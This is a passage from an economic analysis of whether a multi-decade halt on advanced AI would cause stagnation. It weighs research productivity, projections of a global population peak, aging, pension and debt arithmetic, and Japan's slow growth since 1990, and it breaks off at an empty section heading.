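Other researchers have looked for the decline in papers and patents. *The decline of disruptive science and technology* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2021) scores each one from −1 to 1 based on what later authors cite. A paper counts as disruptive and scores high if later authors cite it without its sources. If they cite it together with its sources, it counts as consolidating existing work and scores low. For example, the paper on DNA's double helix was disruptive because biologists could then cite it without also citing Linus Pauling's mistaken triple helix. Average scores have fallen since 1945 for papers and since 1980 for patents.

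Holst and colleagues replied that the decline in average scores might be an artifact of incomplete records. A paper listed with no references gets the highest possible score as soon as anyone cites it, and databases are missing the references of many old papers. As record-keeping improved, the average score would have fallen even if science hadn't changed.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, removed all papers with no recorded references and still found that the average paper's disruptiveness fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. When they applied their critics' statistical model to the original data, the decline was nearly as large as the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one. They also found that a fifth of the items they could check in their critics' data were not research. The data included 456 *For Dummies*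 guides and *The Cat in the Hat Comes Back*.

*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies of the question, most of which report a decline, including some that don't use citations. The list is not independent evidence, because three of the paper's five authors also wrote the original study, and the team searched among works citing that study or three related papers. It does include studies that disagree, such as one by Petersen and colleagues that found almost no trend between 1995 and 2015 after controlling for other changes.

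Even if the decline is real, it is weak evidence about economic growth. Scores fell fastest in the early decades, when growth was strong. Patent scores began to level off between 2000 and 2005, just as American productivity growth slowed. One study in the list found that the share of disruptive papers fell from nearly half in 1965 to under a fifth in 2020, while the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same. So science may be producing as many breakthroughs as ever, but with far more papers per breakthrough. Artificial intelligence was among the exceptions to the decline. Its research papers became more disruptive after 2014, and a halt would restrict much of that work.

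### How fast growth would fade

Jones calculates how long growth takes to move halfway from its current rate to its long-run rate. If growth starts at 2 percent and the long-run rate is 1 percent, this takes 14 years when β is 3, but 203 years when β is 0.2. The premise that growth fades within decades therefore holds only if β is closer to the estimate for the whole economy than to the one for computer chips.

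The next table applies the idea production function to a forty-year halt, with λ = 1 and β = 3. Ideas initially raise incomes by 1 percent a year, as in Jones's accounts, and are the only source of growth.

| Growth in researchers per year | Growth after 20 years | Growth after 40 years | Income after 40 years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.00% | 1.00% | 1.49 |
| 1% | 0.73% | 0.60% | 1.35 |
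| 0% | 0.63% | 0.45% | 1.30 |

Even if the number of researchers never rose again, people would be 30 percent richer after forty years, and growth would take a century to fall to a quarter of a percent a year. Growth would decline more and more slowly because research productivity falls only as fast as new ideas arrive.

Growth could fade even more slowly. Growth data give a much better estimate of the ratio of λ to β than of either number alone. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods, cites pooled estimates in which adding researchers brings strongly diminishing returns while a larger stock of ideas makes discovery only slightly harder. That suggests lower values for both λ and β. If λ is 0.5 and β is 1.5, the long-run growth rate is the same as before, but with a constant number of researchers, growth would still be 0.63 percent after forty years.

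On these numbers, declining research productivity alone could turn 2 percent growth into slow growth within a few decades, but could not bring it near zero. A forty-year halt would lead to stagnation in the strict sense only if the number of researchers shrank or something other than a shortage of ideas held growth back.

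## The population peak and the shrinking workforce

Research needs people of working age, and much of the world will soon have fewer of them. The stagnation objection depends on when the decline starts, because a decline that starts in the 2080s would have little effect on research during a halt that ends in the 2060s.

### Two projections

The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* puts the chance that the world's population will peak this century at 80 percent, up from around 30 percent in the UN's estimate ten years earlier. IISD, a sustainability research institute, reports that in the central projection the population reaches about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and falls to 10.2 billion by 2100.

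The economists Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, expect a much earlier peak. The news report *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time* gives their figure as about 9 billion around 2056, 1.3 billion fewer people and 28 years sooner than the UN's central projection. This is close to the UN's own low scenario, a peak of 8.95 billion in 2053, so the dispute is about which scenario is most likely.

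Part of the disagreement is about whether the world's fertility rate has already fallen below replacement, the level that keeps a population steady. The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have at current birth rates. Replacement is about 2.1 in rich countries but about 2.2 for the world, because more children die in poor countries and some countries have an unusual ratio of boys to girls at birth. The UN's figure for 2026 is 2.23. After adding newer birth counts from countries such as Egypt, Mexico and the Philippines, Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick put it at 2.19 or less. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, reports that 37 countries recorded about 1.65 million fewer births than the UN had projected, a shortfall of 9.3 percent.

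Nobody can measure the world's birth rate to within a few hundredths of a child, and the two economists warn against taking the year 2026 literally. Fernández-Villaverde had earlier put the crossing in 2023, in an interview with Thompson in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*.

A gap of 0.04 children per woman is too small to explain a difference of 1.3 billion people. Most of the difference comes from assumptions about future birth rates. The UN's central projection has high birth rates falling gradually and very low ones recovering a little, while Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's estimate of the peak assumes that the present decline continues.

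Extending a trend can mislead. Scientific American's *What Falling Global Birth Rates Really Mean for the Future* reports that Mexico's rate fell from around two children per woman in 2014 to 1.6 in 2023. At that pace it would reach zero around 2060, which nobody expects. But the jump from 30 to 80 percent in the UN's own estimate means that its demographers' forecasts kept missing in the same direction for a decade. A peak well before the 2080s looks more likely than not, though 2056 may be too early.

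### Why birth rates might stay low

Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's main evidence is a single-factor model, which splits each country's birth rate into a part specific to that country and a part that moves with a worldwide factor. Some countries respond to this factor more strongly than others. If a worldwide shock such as a recession were holding births down, it would appear in the worldwide part, and birth rates might recover together once the shock passed.

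Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper on falling fertility. According to the abstract, the part of the decline shared across countries peaked in 1978, and country-specific trends now drive it. The data cover 236 countries and territories since 1950. The trend is downward in 219 of them and is not leveling off in any. The post's own guess is that the 1978 peak was a delayed effect of birth control.

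The term "country-specific" can mislead, because a standard single-factor model lets countries differ in how strongly they respond to a shared cause but not in when they respond. If the same social change reached Thailand decades after Italy, the model could record it as a trend specific to Thailand. So 219 separate declines don't rule out one underlying cause. The two economists themselves propose a shared cause, modernity, by which they mean a society of large organizations and formal credentials that makes a third child expensive and childlessness easier. They chose this explanation after rejecting income, housing costs, childcare, women's education and urbanization, and they admit that it is a conjecture.

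Two further points in the abstract hold whatever the cause. First, people have whole numbers of children, so a small change in habits moves the average a long way. If half of all women have one child fewer, the rate drops from 1.8 to 1.3. Second, nothing in an economy pushes the rate back towards 2.1 the way a high price brings more wheat to market. A shortage of workers raises wages, but higher wages also mean that people lose more income when they take time off work.

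Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, reach a similar conclusion from different data. They look at how many children women have had over their lifetimes, because postponed births distort annual rates. If every woman has exactly two children but the average age at birth rises by a tenth of a year annually, some of each year's births move into the next year, and the annual rate is 1.8 until the postponement stops. Lifetime births have fallen too, which postponement alone would not cause. They have fallen partly because more women have no children and partly because mothers have fewer, and where they have fallen low, they have not recovered.

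Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect only a small rebound in fertility once postponement ends. Their conclusion, reproduced in Sawyer's mailing-list post *8/10/26* (2026), includes rough guesses by region. The last two columns of the table show what these would mean if they lasted, assuming a replacement level of 2.1, thirty-year generations and no migration.

| Region | Expected births per woman | Size of each generation compared with its parents' | Long-run change in population per year |
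|---|---|---|---|
| East Asia | about 1 | 48% | −2.4% |
| Latin America | about 1.2 | 57% | −1.8% |
| Northern Europe | about 1.5 | 71% | −1.1% |
| Very religious societies | about 1.8 | 86% | −0.5% |

They add that AI or a change in the population's make-up could alter all of this. For example, groups that have many children become a larger share of the young, though even the most fertile societies in the table would shrink.

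### Momentum, and why the workforce peaks first

A population can keep growing for decades after its birth rate falls below replacement. Demographers call this momentum. It happens because the generations now having children are larger than the generations now dying.

In a hypothetical country, everyone spends thirty years as a child, thirty as a worker and thirty in retirement. It starts with 100 children, 80 workers and 60 retirees. From then on, each generation has 10 percent fewer children than it needs to replace itself, or about 1.9 per woman.

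| Year | Children | Workers | Old people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 80 | 60 | 240 |
| 30 | 90 | 100 | 80 | 270 |
| 60 | 81 | 90 | 100 | 271 |
| 90 | 73 | 81 | 90 | 244 |

The number of children falls from the beginning. The workforce peaks in year 30, when the largest generation is working, and the population does not peak until year 60, when that generation has retired. Between those years the country's population hardly changes, but the number of workers falls by a tenth and the number of old people rises by a quarter.

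The number of children in the world has probably already peaked, according to Fernández-Villaverde. IISD reports that one person in four lives in a country whose total population has already peaked, and Aris lists China, Japan, South Korea, Russia and most of Europe among these countries. Brazil and Chile will also have fewer people of working age by 2050, according to Oman Observer's *How shrinking populations fuel divisive politics* (2024).

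### A halt on this calendar

The following shows where a halt starting in 2027 would fall on the two projections. Working age means 20 to 64.

| Length of halt | Ends in | Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's peak (2056) | UN central peak (2084) | Workers at the end who were born after the halt began |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 2047 | 9 years away | 37 years away | None |
| 40 years | 2067 | 11 years past | 17 years away | Those under 40 |
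| 60 years | 2087 | 31 years past | 3 years past | Those under 60 |

The argument about future birth rates barely matters to the workforce during a twenty-year halt, because everyone who will be working in 2047 is already alive or will be within months. For the same reason, no policy to raise births could add any workers in that time. The two projections diverge over forty years and differ greatly over sixty.

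World totals understate the problem for research. Much of the world's research takes place in countries whose populations have already peaked, while most remaining population growth will come in poorer countries that so far do little research. Whether the number of researchers shrinks during a halt depends a good deal on how many people from those poorer countries become researchers.

### Knowledge with fewer researchers

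In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), Charles Jones modeled how the production of ideas changes when the number of researchers keeps falling. In models of this type, a constant number of researchers can add to knowledge forever, though ever more slowly. If the number shrinks steadily, knowledge approaches a ceiling, and living standards stop rising while the population dwindles away. Jones also found that a society can get stuck on this path if it adopts the best policy too late.

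With λ = 1, the equation has an exact solution. If knowledge starts at 1 and grows at first by *g* a year, and the number of researchers shrinks at a rate *n*, then after *t* years

knowledge = [1 + β*g* (1 − e^(−*nt*)) / *n*]^(1/β)

The fraction (1 − e^(−*nt*)) / *n* is the total research done so far, counted in years of work by today's research workforce. It approaches 1/*n* over time. A workforce that shrinks by 1 percent a year will therefore only ever do as much research as today's workforce would do in a hundred years.

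The next table uses the same values as before, β = 3 and initial growth of 1 percent a year.

| Years from now | Constant number of researchers | Shrinking 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.17 | 1.16 |
| 40 | 1.30 | 1.26 |
| 60 | 1.41 | 1.33 |
| 100 | 1.59 | 1.43 |
| 200 | 1.91 | 1.53 |
| Eventually | No limit | 1.59 |

After forty years, the society with a shrinking number of researchers is only about 3 percent poorer than the one with a constant number. After two centuries, it is 20 percent poorer and has almost stopped advancing. Population decline seriously threatens long-run progress, but little of the damage occurs within the length of any halt that people have seriously discussed.

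The ceiling is also quite sensitive to λ and β, which economists know poorly. If λ is 0.5 and β is 1.5, knowledge levels off at 2.5 times today's level instead of 1.59 times. A shrinking population also does not have to mean fewer researchers right away. If the share of people doing research kept rising by 2 percent a year while the population fell by 1 percent, the number of researchers would still grow by about 1 percent a year.

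A shrinking population has a much larger effect on the size of the economy than on income per person. After shrinking by 1 percent a year for forty years, the country in the table has 67 percent of its original population. If ideas are the only source of growth, each person is 26 percent richer, but total output is 16 percent smaller.

### Aging and growth

During a halt, a change in the share of people who work is likely to matter more than a shortage of researchers. If the working-age share of the population fell from 62 to 55 percent over forty years and nothing else changed, output per person would end up 11 percent lower than otherwise, a loss of about 0.3 percentage points of growth a year. Later retirement would reduce the loss.

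Older workforces might also be less productive. Maestas, Mullen and Powell tested this in *The Effect of Population Aging on Economic Growth, the Labor Force, and Productivity* (2023) by comparing American states that aged at different speeds. Young people move to places with plenty of jobs, so a weak economy can itself make a state older. To separate out the effect of aging, they predicted how fast each state would age from the ages of the people who had lived there earlier. States predicted to age faster had slower growth in output per person. Most of the loss came from slower growth in what each worker produced, and the rest from having fewer people at work, so later retirement alone would probably not solve the problem.

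Comparisons between countries are more encouraging. In *Secular Stagnation?* (2017), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found no sign that countries that had aged faster since 1990 had slower economic growth per person, which they attributed to automation. In *Demographics and Automation* (2022), they found that faster-aging countries had installed more industrial robots. They argued that aging causes a shortage of the middle-aged workers who do much of the manual work in factories, which makes robots a better investment.

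These findings can both be true. American states share a national market for machines and technology, so comparing them mostly misses any invention that aging prompts nationwide. Comparisons between countries can detect that effect, but countries differ in many other ways, and there are too few to rule out other explanations. The Acemoglu and Restrepo result is therefore good evidence that aging doesn't have to slow growth, but weaker evidence that it generally won't.

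During a halt, factories could keep buying ordinary industrial robots, which need no advanced AI. But manufacturing is a small part of most rich economies, and an aging country needs more nurses and home carers, whose work today's robots do badly. If automation is the reason aging has done so little harm, a ban on more capable AI would remove some of the next opportunities to automate just as workers become scarcer. How many it would remove depends on what robots can do with existing and narrow AI.

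### Is a smaller world a poorer one?

Geruso and Spears make the broader case against depopulation in their book *After the Spike* (2025). They argue that people benefit from one another's existence because one person's discovery is useful to everyone, and because many good things are worth making only if enough people want them. A drug for a rare disease costs about as much to develop for ten thousand patients as for a million. They add that the population will fall too late to help much with climate change. They would like the population to level off rather than keep growing, and they reject forcing anyone to have children.

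A common reply is that fewer people would each have more of everything else. The article *Shrinking without sinking* points out that capital per person rises in a shrinking population, which should raise productivity, and that young people cost society a lot too. In the textbook growth model, the effect of having more capital per person is fairly large. Consider a country that saves 20 percent of its output, loses 5 percent of its capital each year to wear and tear, and improves its technology by 1 percent a year. If its workforce grows by 1 percent a year, its capital settles at 2.9 times annual output. If the workforce shrinks by 1 percent a year, capital settles at 4 times annual output, and each worker produces about 18 percent more. Roughly three quarters of that gain would arrive within forty years.

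Over a forty-year halt, the examples above imply that extra capital would raise income per person by about 13 percent, while fewer researchers would lower it by 7 percent and fewer workers per person would lower it by 11 percent. Income per person would end up only 6 or 7 percent lower than in a society whose workforce grew. This estimate assumes that people keep saving at the same rate, but retired people tend to spend their savings, and investment may fall when there are fewer workers to equip. It also leaves out any decline in productivity as workers age, which Maestas, Mullen and Powell found to be the larger part of the damage.

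Geruso and Spears have a stronger case over centuries, when more capital no longer helps and research has nearly stopped. But a forecast that far ahead assumes that the number of children people want won't change, though it changed drastically in fifty years. Over the next few decades, the more pressing problem is that pensions and government debts don't shrink with the population.

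## Pensions, health care and public debt in aging countries

Most rich countries run pay-as-you-go pensions, in which today's workers pay for today's pensioners. The share of wages this takes depends on two numbers. The benefit ratio is the average pension as a share of the average wage. The old-age dependency ratio is the number of people aged 65 and over for every 100 people of working age. If everyone of working age has a job and everyone over 65 draws a pension, then

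contribution rate = benefit ratio × dependency ratio / 100

If pensions equal half the average wage, they take 15 percent of wages when there are 30 old people for every 100 of working age, and 25 percent when there are 50. To keep that share at 15 percent with 50 old people per 100, a government would have to let pensions fall to 30 percent of the average wage.

Productivity does not appear in this formula because if wages and pensions both double, workers give up the same share of their wages as before. Growth reduces this share only where pensions rise more slowly than wages, as they do in the United States. Social Security bases a new retiree's benefit on wages but afterwards raises it only in line with prices. Over a twenty-year retirement, the average pension is therefore worth about 82 percent of a new one if real wages grow by 2 percent a year, and 91 percent if they grow by 1 percent.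 Halving wage growth from 2 to 1 percent would eventually raise the cost of such pensions relative to wages by about a tenth, compared with the two-thirds increase caused by aging in the example above.

Aging also raises public spending on health care and long-term care, which old people use more, and lowers income and payroll tax revenue because there are fewer workers.

### Official projections

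The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) projects the American budget assuming that current laws stay in place. CBO (2026) expects federal debt to rise from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 120 percent in 2036. Its longer projection, which CRFB's *Debt Rises to 175% of GDP Under CBO’s Long-Term Outlook* summarizes, has debt reaching 175 percent of GDP in 2056 and the annual deficit growing from 5.8 percent of GDP now to 9.1 percent.

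Most of that increase is interest. According to American Action Forum's *CBO Projects Troubling Long-Term Budget Outlook*, interest payments grow from 3.3 to 6.9 percent of GDP by 2056, while Social Security and the main health programs grow from 11.2 to 14.1 percent. The primary deficit, which excludes interest, stays a little above 2 percent because revenue rises and other spending shrinks relative to GDP. In *An update on the federal budget outlook*, Auerbach and Gale likewise attribute the rising debt to persistent primary deficits and growing interest costs. So aging helps sustain the American budget deficit, although it did not create it. If Social Security and health programs stayed at 11.2 percent of GDP and nothing else changed, the government would have a small primary surplus by 2056.

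Europe's official figures look milder. Moshammer and Schroth (2024), in *Ageing cost projections*, report that public spending on pensions, health care, long-term care and education in the euro area will rise from 24.1 percent of GDP to 25.6 percent by 2070. The European Central Bank also reports a scenario with costlier health and long-term care, in which the total increase by 2070 could be 4 percentage points. These figures come from the European Union's 2024 Ageing Report and are still the latest. The European Commission's *2027 Ageing Report. Underlying Assumptions & Projection Methodologies* (2026) sets out new assumptions, but the new cost projections are not due until spring 2027.

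The European increase is so small partly because pensioners will bear some of the cost. The Council of the EU (2024) notes that benefit ratios will decline in many member states, and that holding them steady would sharply raise pension spending in several. It also notes that slower productivity growth would raise age-related spending as a share of GDP. The European Commission's *Long-term labour market implications of demographic changes in the EU* (2026) projects that the EU population will peak at 453 million in 2029, and that having more women and older people in work will offset only part of the decline in the working-age population.

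South Korea is aging faster than any of these countries, and its finance ministry projects that public debt could reach 173.4 percent of GDP by 2065, according to Asia Business Daily's *National Debt-to-GDP Ratio Could Reach 173% in 40 Years*. The parliament's budget office projects that debt will pass 100 percent of GDP by 2050 (Choi 2025, *Report warns of explosive debt increase, growth freeze in South Korea*). But Korea starts from a better position than most rich countries, and Asia Business Daily reported that a presidential adviser, Ryu Deokhyun, objected that the ministry's scenario "assumes we do nothing in the future". Nearly all such projections likewise show where present laws lead, without predicting how governments will respond.

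For the United States, the official projection from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) is also a fair guide to a future without advanced AI. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner point out in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) that CBO expects AI to add only 0.1 percentage points to annual productivity growth over the coming decade. A halt would therefore remove little of the growth that CBO projects, though growth could also fade for other reasons. American Action Forum describes a 2024 CBO scenario in which productivity grows half a percentage point more slowly each year than CBO expected, and debt reaches 211 percent of GDP by 2054.

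### The debt rule

Governments rarely pay off their debts. They only need to keep them from growing faster than the economy for very long. Suppose a government owes *d* as a share of last year's GDP, pays interest at a rate *r*, and GDP grows at a rate *g*, with both rates including inflation. If taxes exactly cover all spending except interest, the debt grows by a factor of 1 + *r* and GDP by a factor of 1 + *g*, so the ratio becomes *d*(1 + *r*)/(1 + *g*). To bring the ratio back to *d*, the government needs a primary surplus, as a share of this year's GDP, of

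*d*(1 + *r*)/(1 + *g*) − *d* = *d*(*r* − *g*)/(1 + *g*)

If debt is 100 percent of GDP and both interest and growth are 4 percent, the required surplus is zero. If growth falls to 3 percent while interest stays at 4, the required surplus rises to about 1 percent of GDP. The last column of the table shows what happens if the government instead runs a primary deficit of 2 percent of GDP every year, roughly what CBO projects for the United States.

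| Growth, including inflation | Interest rate | Primary surplus that keeps debt at 100% of GDP | Debt after 40 years with a 2% primary deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | −1.0% | 135% |
| 4% | 4% | 0% | 180% |
| 3% | 4% | 1.0% | 244% |
| 2% | 4% | 2.0% | 337% |
| 3% | 3% | 0% | 180% |

The last row matters for the stagnation objection because slow growth does not make existing debt harder to carry if interest rates fall as much as growth does. CBO assumes that interest rates move about as much as productivity growth, and in its slow-productivity scenario they end up half a percentage point lower. Debt still rises in that scenario, mainly because spending programs don't shrink when growth slows.

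Interest rates also might not fall far enough in a shrinking country. The rule uses growth in total output, so if output per person grows by 1 percent a year, the population shrinks by 1 percent and prices rise by 2 percent, *g* is only about 2 percent. People there are getting richer, but their government's debts will outgrow its tax base unless it can borrow at 2 percent or runs a surplus.

### Could AI stabilize American debt?

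Tyler Cowen said in a May 2026 speech that if AI raises economic growth only from 2 to 2.5 percent, American debt "actually converges to a manageable level" instead of exploding (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age*).

The economist Justin Wolfers doubts that AI will bring enough growth to fix the US debt. *Can America Grow Its Way Out of Debt?* (Wolfers, 2026) uses a simplified version of the debt rule, in which debt is about equal to GDP. To keep debt from rising relative to GDP, real growth then has to exceed the real interest rate by the size of the primary deficit. With a real interest rate of 3 percent and a primary deficit of 3 percent of GDP, the economy would have to grow by 6 percent a year. According to *AI Won't Fix Our Debt* (Wolfers, 2026), economists who are excited about AI expect growth of about 3 percent, while technologists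 expect 10 percent or more. Wolfers allows that the technologists could be right, but would bet a million dollars at even odds against growth averaging 6 percent over the next decade.

Six percent is probably too high a threshold for now. The government pays interest of about 3 percent of GDP on debt of about 100 percent of GDP, so its average interest rate is about 3 percent, or about 1 percent after subtracting 2 percent inflation. Adding a primary deficit of 3 percent of GDP gives a threshold of about 4 percent real growth. A speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Can AI Help the U.S. ‘Grow’ Its Way Out of Debt?* also put the necessary growth "in the fours". The threshold would move towards 6 percent as the government replaced old debt with new debt at higher rates.

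Steil and Schuster (2026), in *Can We “Grow Our Way” Out of Debt?*, find that 3 percent growth would be enough to roughly stabilize the debt ratio. Their figure may be lower than Wolfers's because sustained growth shrinks the primary deficit, which Wolfers holds fixed. But they note that the United States has reached 3 percent growth in only five calendar years since 2000.

Dynan and colleagues come closest to testing Cowen's claim. In their first scenario, AI adds half a point a year to productivity growth in private business outside farming for thirty years, on top of CBO's forecast, and everyone's income rises in proportion. GDP ends up 16 percent higher, which almost exactly matches the extra half point of annual growth that Cowen expects. Debt in 2056 is then 136 percent of GDP instead of the 175 percent CBO projects, so AI prevents about half of the increase, but debt still rises under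 current law. In modeling by the Budget Lab at Yale, debt levels off only in the most optimistic case, with strong productivity growth and no mass unemployment, according to Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026).

A larger boost from AI would bring public finances closer to sustainability. In *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026) model the federal budget over ten years. They use past productivity booms to estimate how an AI boom would affect output and interest rates, then add effects more specific to AI on death rates, employment and military spending. Their four scenarios are an ordinary broad productivity boom, one that disrupts the labor market, one that mainly improves health, and a combination of all three.

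In the ordinary boom, a once-in-a-generation event, the annual deficit falls from about 6 percent of GDP to 2 percent. Bove (2026) reports the saving as $2.2 trillion in 2036, when CBO expects a deficit of $3.1 trillion. But the effects particular to AI could offset more than half of that saving, leaving a deficit of at least $2 trillion. Harris and colleagues conclude that AI could improve the budget a great deal but is unlikely to fix it without other measures. They also find that the growth rate matters far more than any other assumption. Their model covers only ten years, so it misses most of the compounding that makes growth valuable over a forty-year halt and most of the cost of longer retirements.

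None of these studies covers explosive growth. In the extreme scenario from Anthropic's economists, output in 2030 is 32 percent higher than without AI. That would cut a debt of 100 percent of GDP to about 76 percent, before any change in taxes or spending. People who expect growth like this can reasonably say that a halt would give up a way out of the debt problem, but at the growth rates most economists expect, AI would bring only partial relief.

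### Why faster growth helps less than it seems

In the first scenario of Dynan and colleagues, growth reduces debt mainly because spending other than interest grows more slowly than the economy. This accounts for 30 of the 39 points by which debt falls. Another 7 come from the combined effect of higher GDP and higher interest rates on existing debt, and only 2 come from higher revenue relative to GDP.

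This saving requires pensions and public services to grow more slowly than the rest of the economy. New pensioners' benefits are indexed to wages and rise fully with productivity, so the saving on pensions comes from people who have already retired. Health spending also tends to rise with incomes, which limits the saving. Politicians could let the rest of the budget shrink relative to GDP, but they usually haven't. Dynan and colleagues find no long-term trend in revenue, defense spending or most smaller programs as a share of GDP, and they warn that the gain may be "at least partly illusory" if Congress keeps those shares steady.

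Higher interest rates also offset some of the gain. Faster growth makes investment more attractive, so the government has to offer higher rates to attract savings. If interest rates did not rise in the first scenario, debt after thirty years would be lower by another 12 percent of GDP.

The kind of income AI produces also matters, because the United States taxes capital more lightly than labor. Dynan and colleagues' second scenario has the same growth as the first, but all the additional income goes to the richest fifth of people. Debt falls by 49 points, and the greater inequality helps the budget because these people pay higher tax rates. In the fourth scenario, AI adds a full point to productivity growth, 6 percent of workers lose their jobs, and all the additional income goes to rich owners of capital. Dynan and colleagues assume a tax rate of 15 percent on that income, compared with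 25.9 percent for the richest fifth in general. Debt again falls by 49 points, even though the boost to productivity is twice as large. If the rich received the same gains partly as wages, debt would fall by 94 points and end up lower than it is today.

Finally, AI may help people live longer. If pensioners live 22 years after retiring instead of 20, each costs about 10 percent more in pensions, plus additional care. Longer lives are among the best reasons to want AI, but governments would still have to fund the extra spending.

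A halt would prevent the growth that causes these offsetting costs, and so avoid most of them. Interest rates would stay lower, and workers would keep a larger share of income and keep paying most of the tax. Applying today's tax rates to the lost output therefore overestimates the fiscal damage of a halt.

### Too expensive, or a dispute over who pays?

The claim that aging countries can't afford slow growth could mean that they lack the resources to support their old people, or that their voters won't agree on how to share those resources. The Congressional Budget Office projects that U.S. spending on Social Security and health programs will rise by 2.9 percentage points of GDP over thirty years. If output per person grows by only 1 percent a year, the amount left for everything else will still be about 30 percent larger per person than today. At 0.5 percent growth, it will be 12 percent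 larger. Growth of about 0.1 percent a year would keep it at today's level, though the programs would take a somewhat larger share of GDP if growth were that slow.

The pension example from the beginning of this section is a harsher test, because pensions keep pace with wages and contributions rise from 15 to 25 percent of wages. Without growth, workers' take-home pay falls by 12 percent. Growth of 0.3 percent a year for forty years would prevent this. In the earlier calculation for a society whose research workforce shrinks by 1 percent a year, productivity still rose by 26 percent over forty years, which would leave take-home pay about 11 percent higher than today even after the increase in contributions.

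Closing the gap in the American budget would take a substantial but ordinary amount of money. If the interest rate were one percentage point above the growth rate, the government would have to turn a primary deficit of 2.6 percent of GDP into a surplus of 1 percent to hold debt at its present share of GDP. Doing this entirely through taxes would raise federal revenue from 17.5 to about 21 percent of GDP. Euro-area governments already spend more than that on pensions, care, health and education alone.

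Americans disagree about who should provide the money. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research group, says that recent tax cuts greatly widened the budget gap. Boccia (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, blames spending growth. Both treat the gap as the result of political choices. In The Marginal Revolution Podcast's *America's Debt* (2025), Cowen argues that the country's debt looks much less alarming when compared with its wealth, and the hosts ask whether the issue is America's ability to afford its debt or only its willingness to pay.

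More growth may not settle this dispute. Dynan and colleagues point out that inflation-adjusted median income in the United States is more than 50 percent higher than it was half a century ago, yet few voters support higher taxes or lower benefits. In Tuoi Tre News' *AI boom will be no free pass for debt-laden major economies* (2026), economists who spoke to Reuters about other indebted countries thought an AI boom might give governments time to repair their finances but would not do most of the repair itself.

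On this evidence, the premise is wrong about what slowly growing societies can afford. It is much stronger if growth per person stops, because every additional pension then lowers somebody else's standard of living. It also has some force in a country that postpones the decision for decades. With debt at 175 percent of GDP, a rise of one percentage point in interest rates eventually costs the government 1.75 percent of GDP a year instead of 1 percent, so a financial panic that would be unpleasant today could become very hard to manage.

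A government that never agrees on tax rises or spending cuts can still fund itself through inflation or by forcing banks and pension funds to lend to it at low interest rates. Both methods take money from savers, many of whom are old. More spending also cannot remove a shortage of nurses and carers, because higher wages draw them from other work and a shrinking workforce has fewer people to spare.

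## Japan since 1990: slow growth without collapse

Japan is an early test of whether aging and slow growth lead to decline. Its birth rate fell below replacement in 1974. Between 1991 and 2019, its working-age population shrank by 14 percent and its total output grew by only 0.83 percent a year. Output per person still grew by 0.76 percent a year, so Japan did not stagnate in the strict sense. The average Japanese person became about 24 percent richer over those 28 years, while the average American became 57 percent richer.

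Life in Japan has not become shorter or more dangerous. Life expectancy is about 85 years, among the highest in the world, according to slides by Fernández-Villaverde, Ventura and Yao (2024) for *The Wealth of Working Nations*. Murder is very rare, and recorded crime has fallen in most years since the early 2000s. The clearest damage is outside the big cities. Fernández-Villaverde told the Works in Progress podcast that when a country like Japan loses a tenth of its people, Tokyo keeps growing while some towns lose 30 or 40 percent and have to close schools and hospitals.

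Japan's population is now falling quickly. RYT9's Thai-language report on Japanese births (2026) puts the 2025 census count at 123 million, 3.1 million fewer than in 2020. The total fertility rate fell to 1.14 in 2025, according to Xinhua's *Japan births, fertility rate hit record lows in 2025*. Japanese nationals had 671,236 children that year, and government researchers had not expected so few until about 2040. Births then rose 0.4 percent in the first half of 2026, the first such increase in 11 years. Xinhua's *Births to Japanese nationals rise for 1st time in 11 years* (2026) links the increase partly to a recent rise in marriages.

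Japan's output shrank at an annual rate of 0.1 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Xinhua's *Japan's Q3 real GDP shrinks 0.1 pct* (2026) attributes this to higher prices, an earthquake and a rainy summer. The IMF's *Japan* report for 2025 estimates that the economy's sustainable growth rate is only about 0.5 percent, so such small contractions are normal. Fernández-Villaverde made the same point about aging countries in general in a Hoover Institution interview. If productivity grows by 1.2 percent a year and the workforce shrinks by 1 percent, output grows by 0.2 percent on average and falls in about half of all years.

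### Output per working-age adult

*The Wealth of Working Nations* (Fernández-Villaverde, Ventura and Yao, 2023) calculates output per person aged 15 to 64 for Spain and the seven large, rich economies of the G7 from 1991 to 2019.

| Growth per year, 1991–2019 | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 0.83% | 2.58% |
| Output per person | 0.76% | 1.63% |
| Output per working-age adult | 1.39% | 1.65% |
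| Output per hour worked | 1.26% | 1.53% |
| Output per worker | 0.65% | 1.49% |
| Number of working-age adults | −0.54% | 0.91% |

America's total output grew three times as fast as Japan's, but its output per working-age adult grew only slightly faster. Japan's workforce was shrinking, so its output per working-age adult would have had to grow 3.12 percent a year to match American growth in total output. In none of the eight countries did output per working-age adult grow at much more than half that rate.

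Aging accounts for about two thirds of the difference between Japan and the United States in growth in output per person. The share of Japanese who are of working age fell by 0.62 percent a year, while the American share hardly changed. The rest of the difference comes from Japan's slower growth in output per working-age adult.

Between 1998 and 2019, Japan even grew slightly more per working-age adult than the United States, by a total of 31.9 percent against 29.5 percent. This comparison makes Japan look better because it leaves out the worst years after the crash of the early 1990s. Fernández-Villaverde told a Hoover Institution seminar that he found the starting year by working backwards until the two countries had grown equally.

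### Limits of the measure

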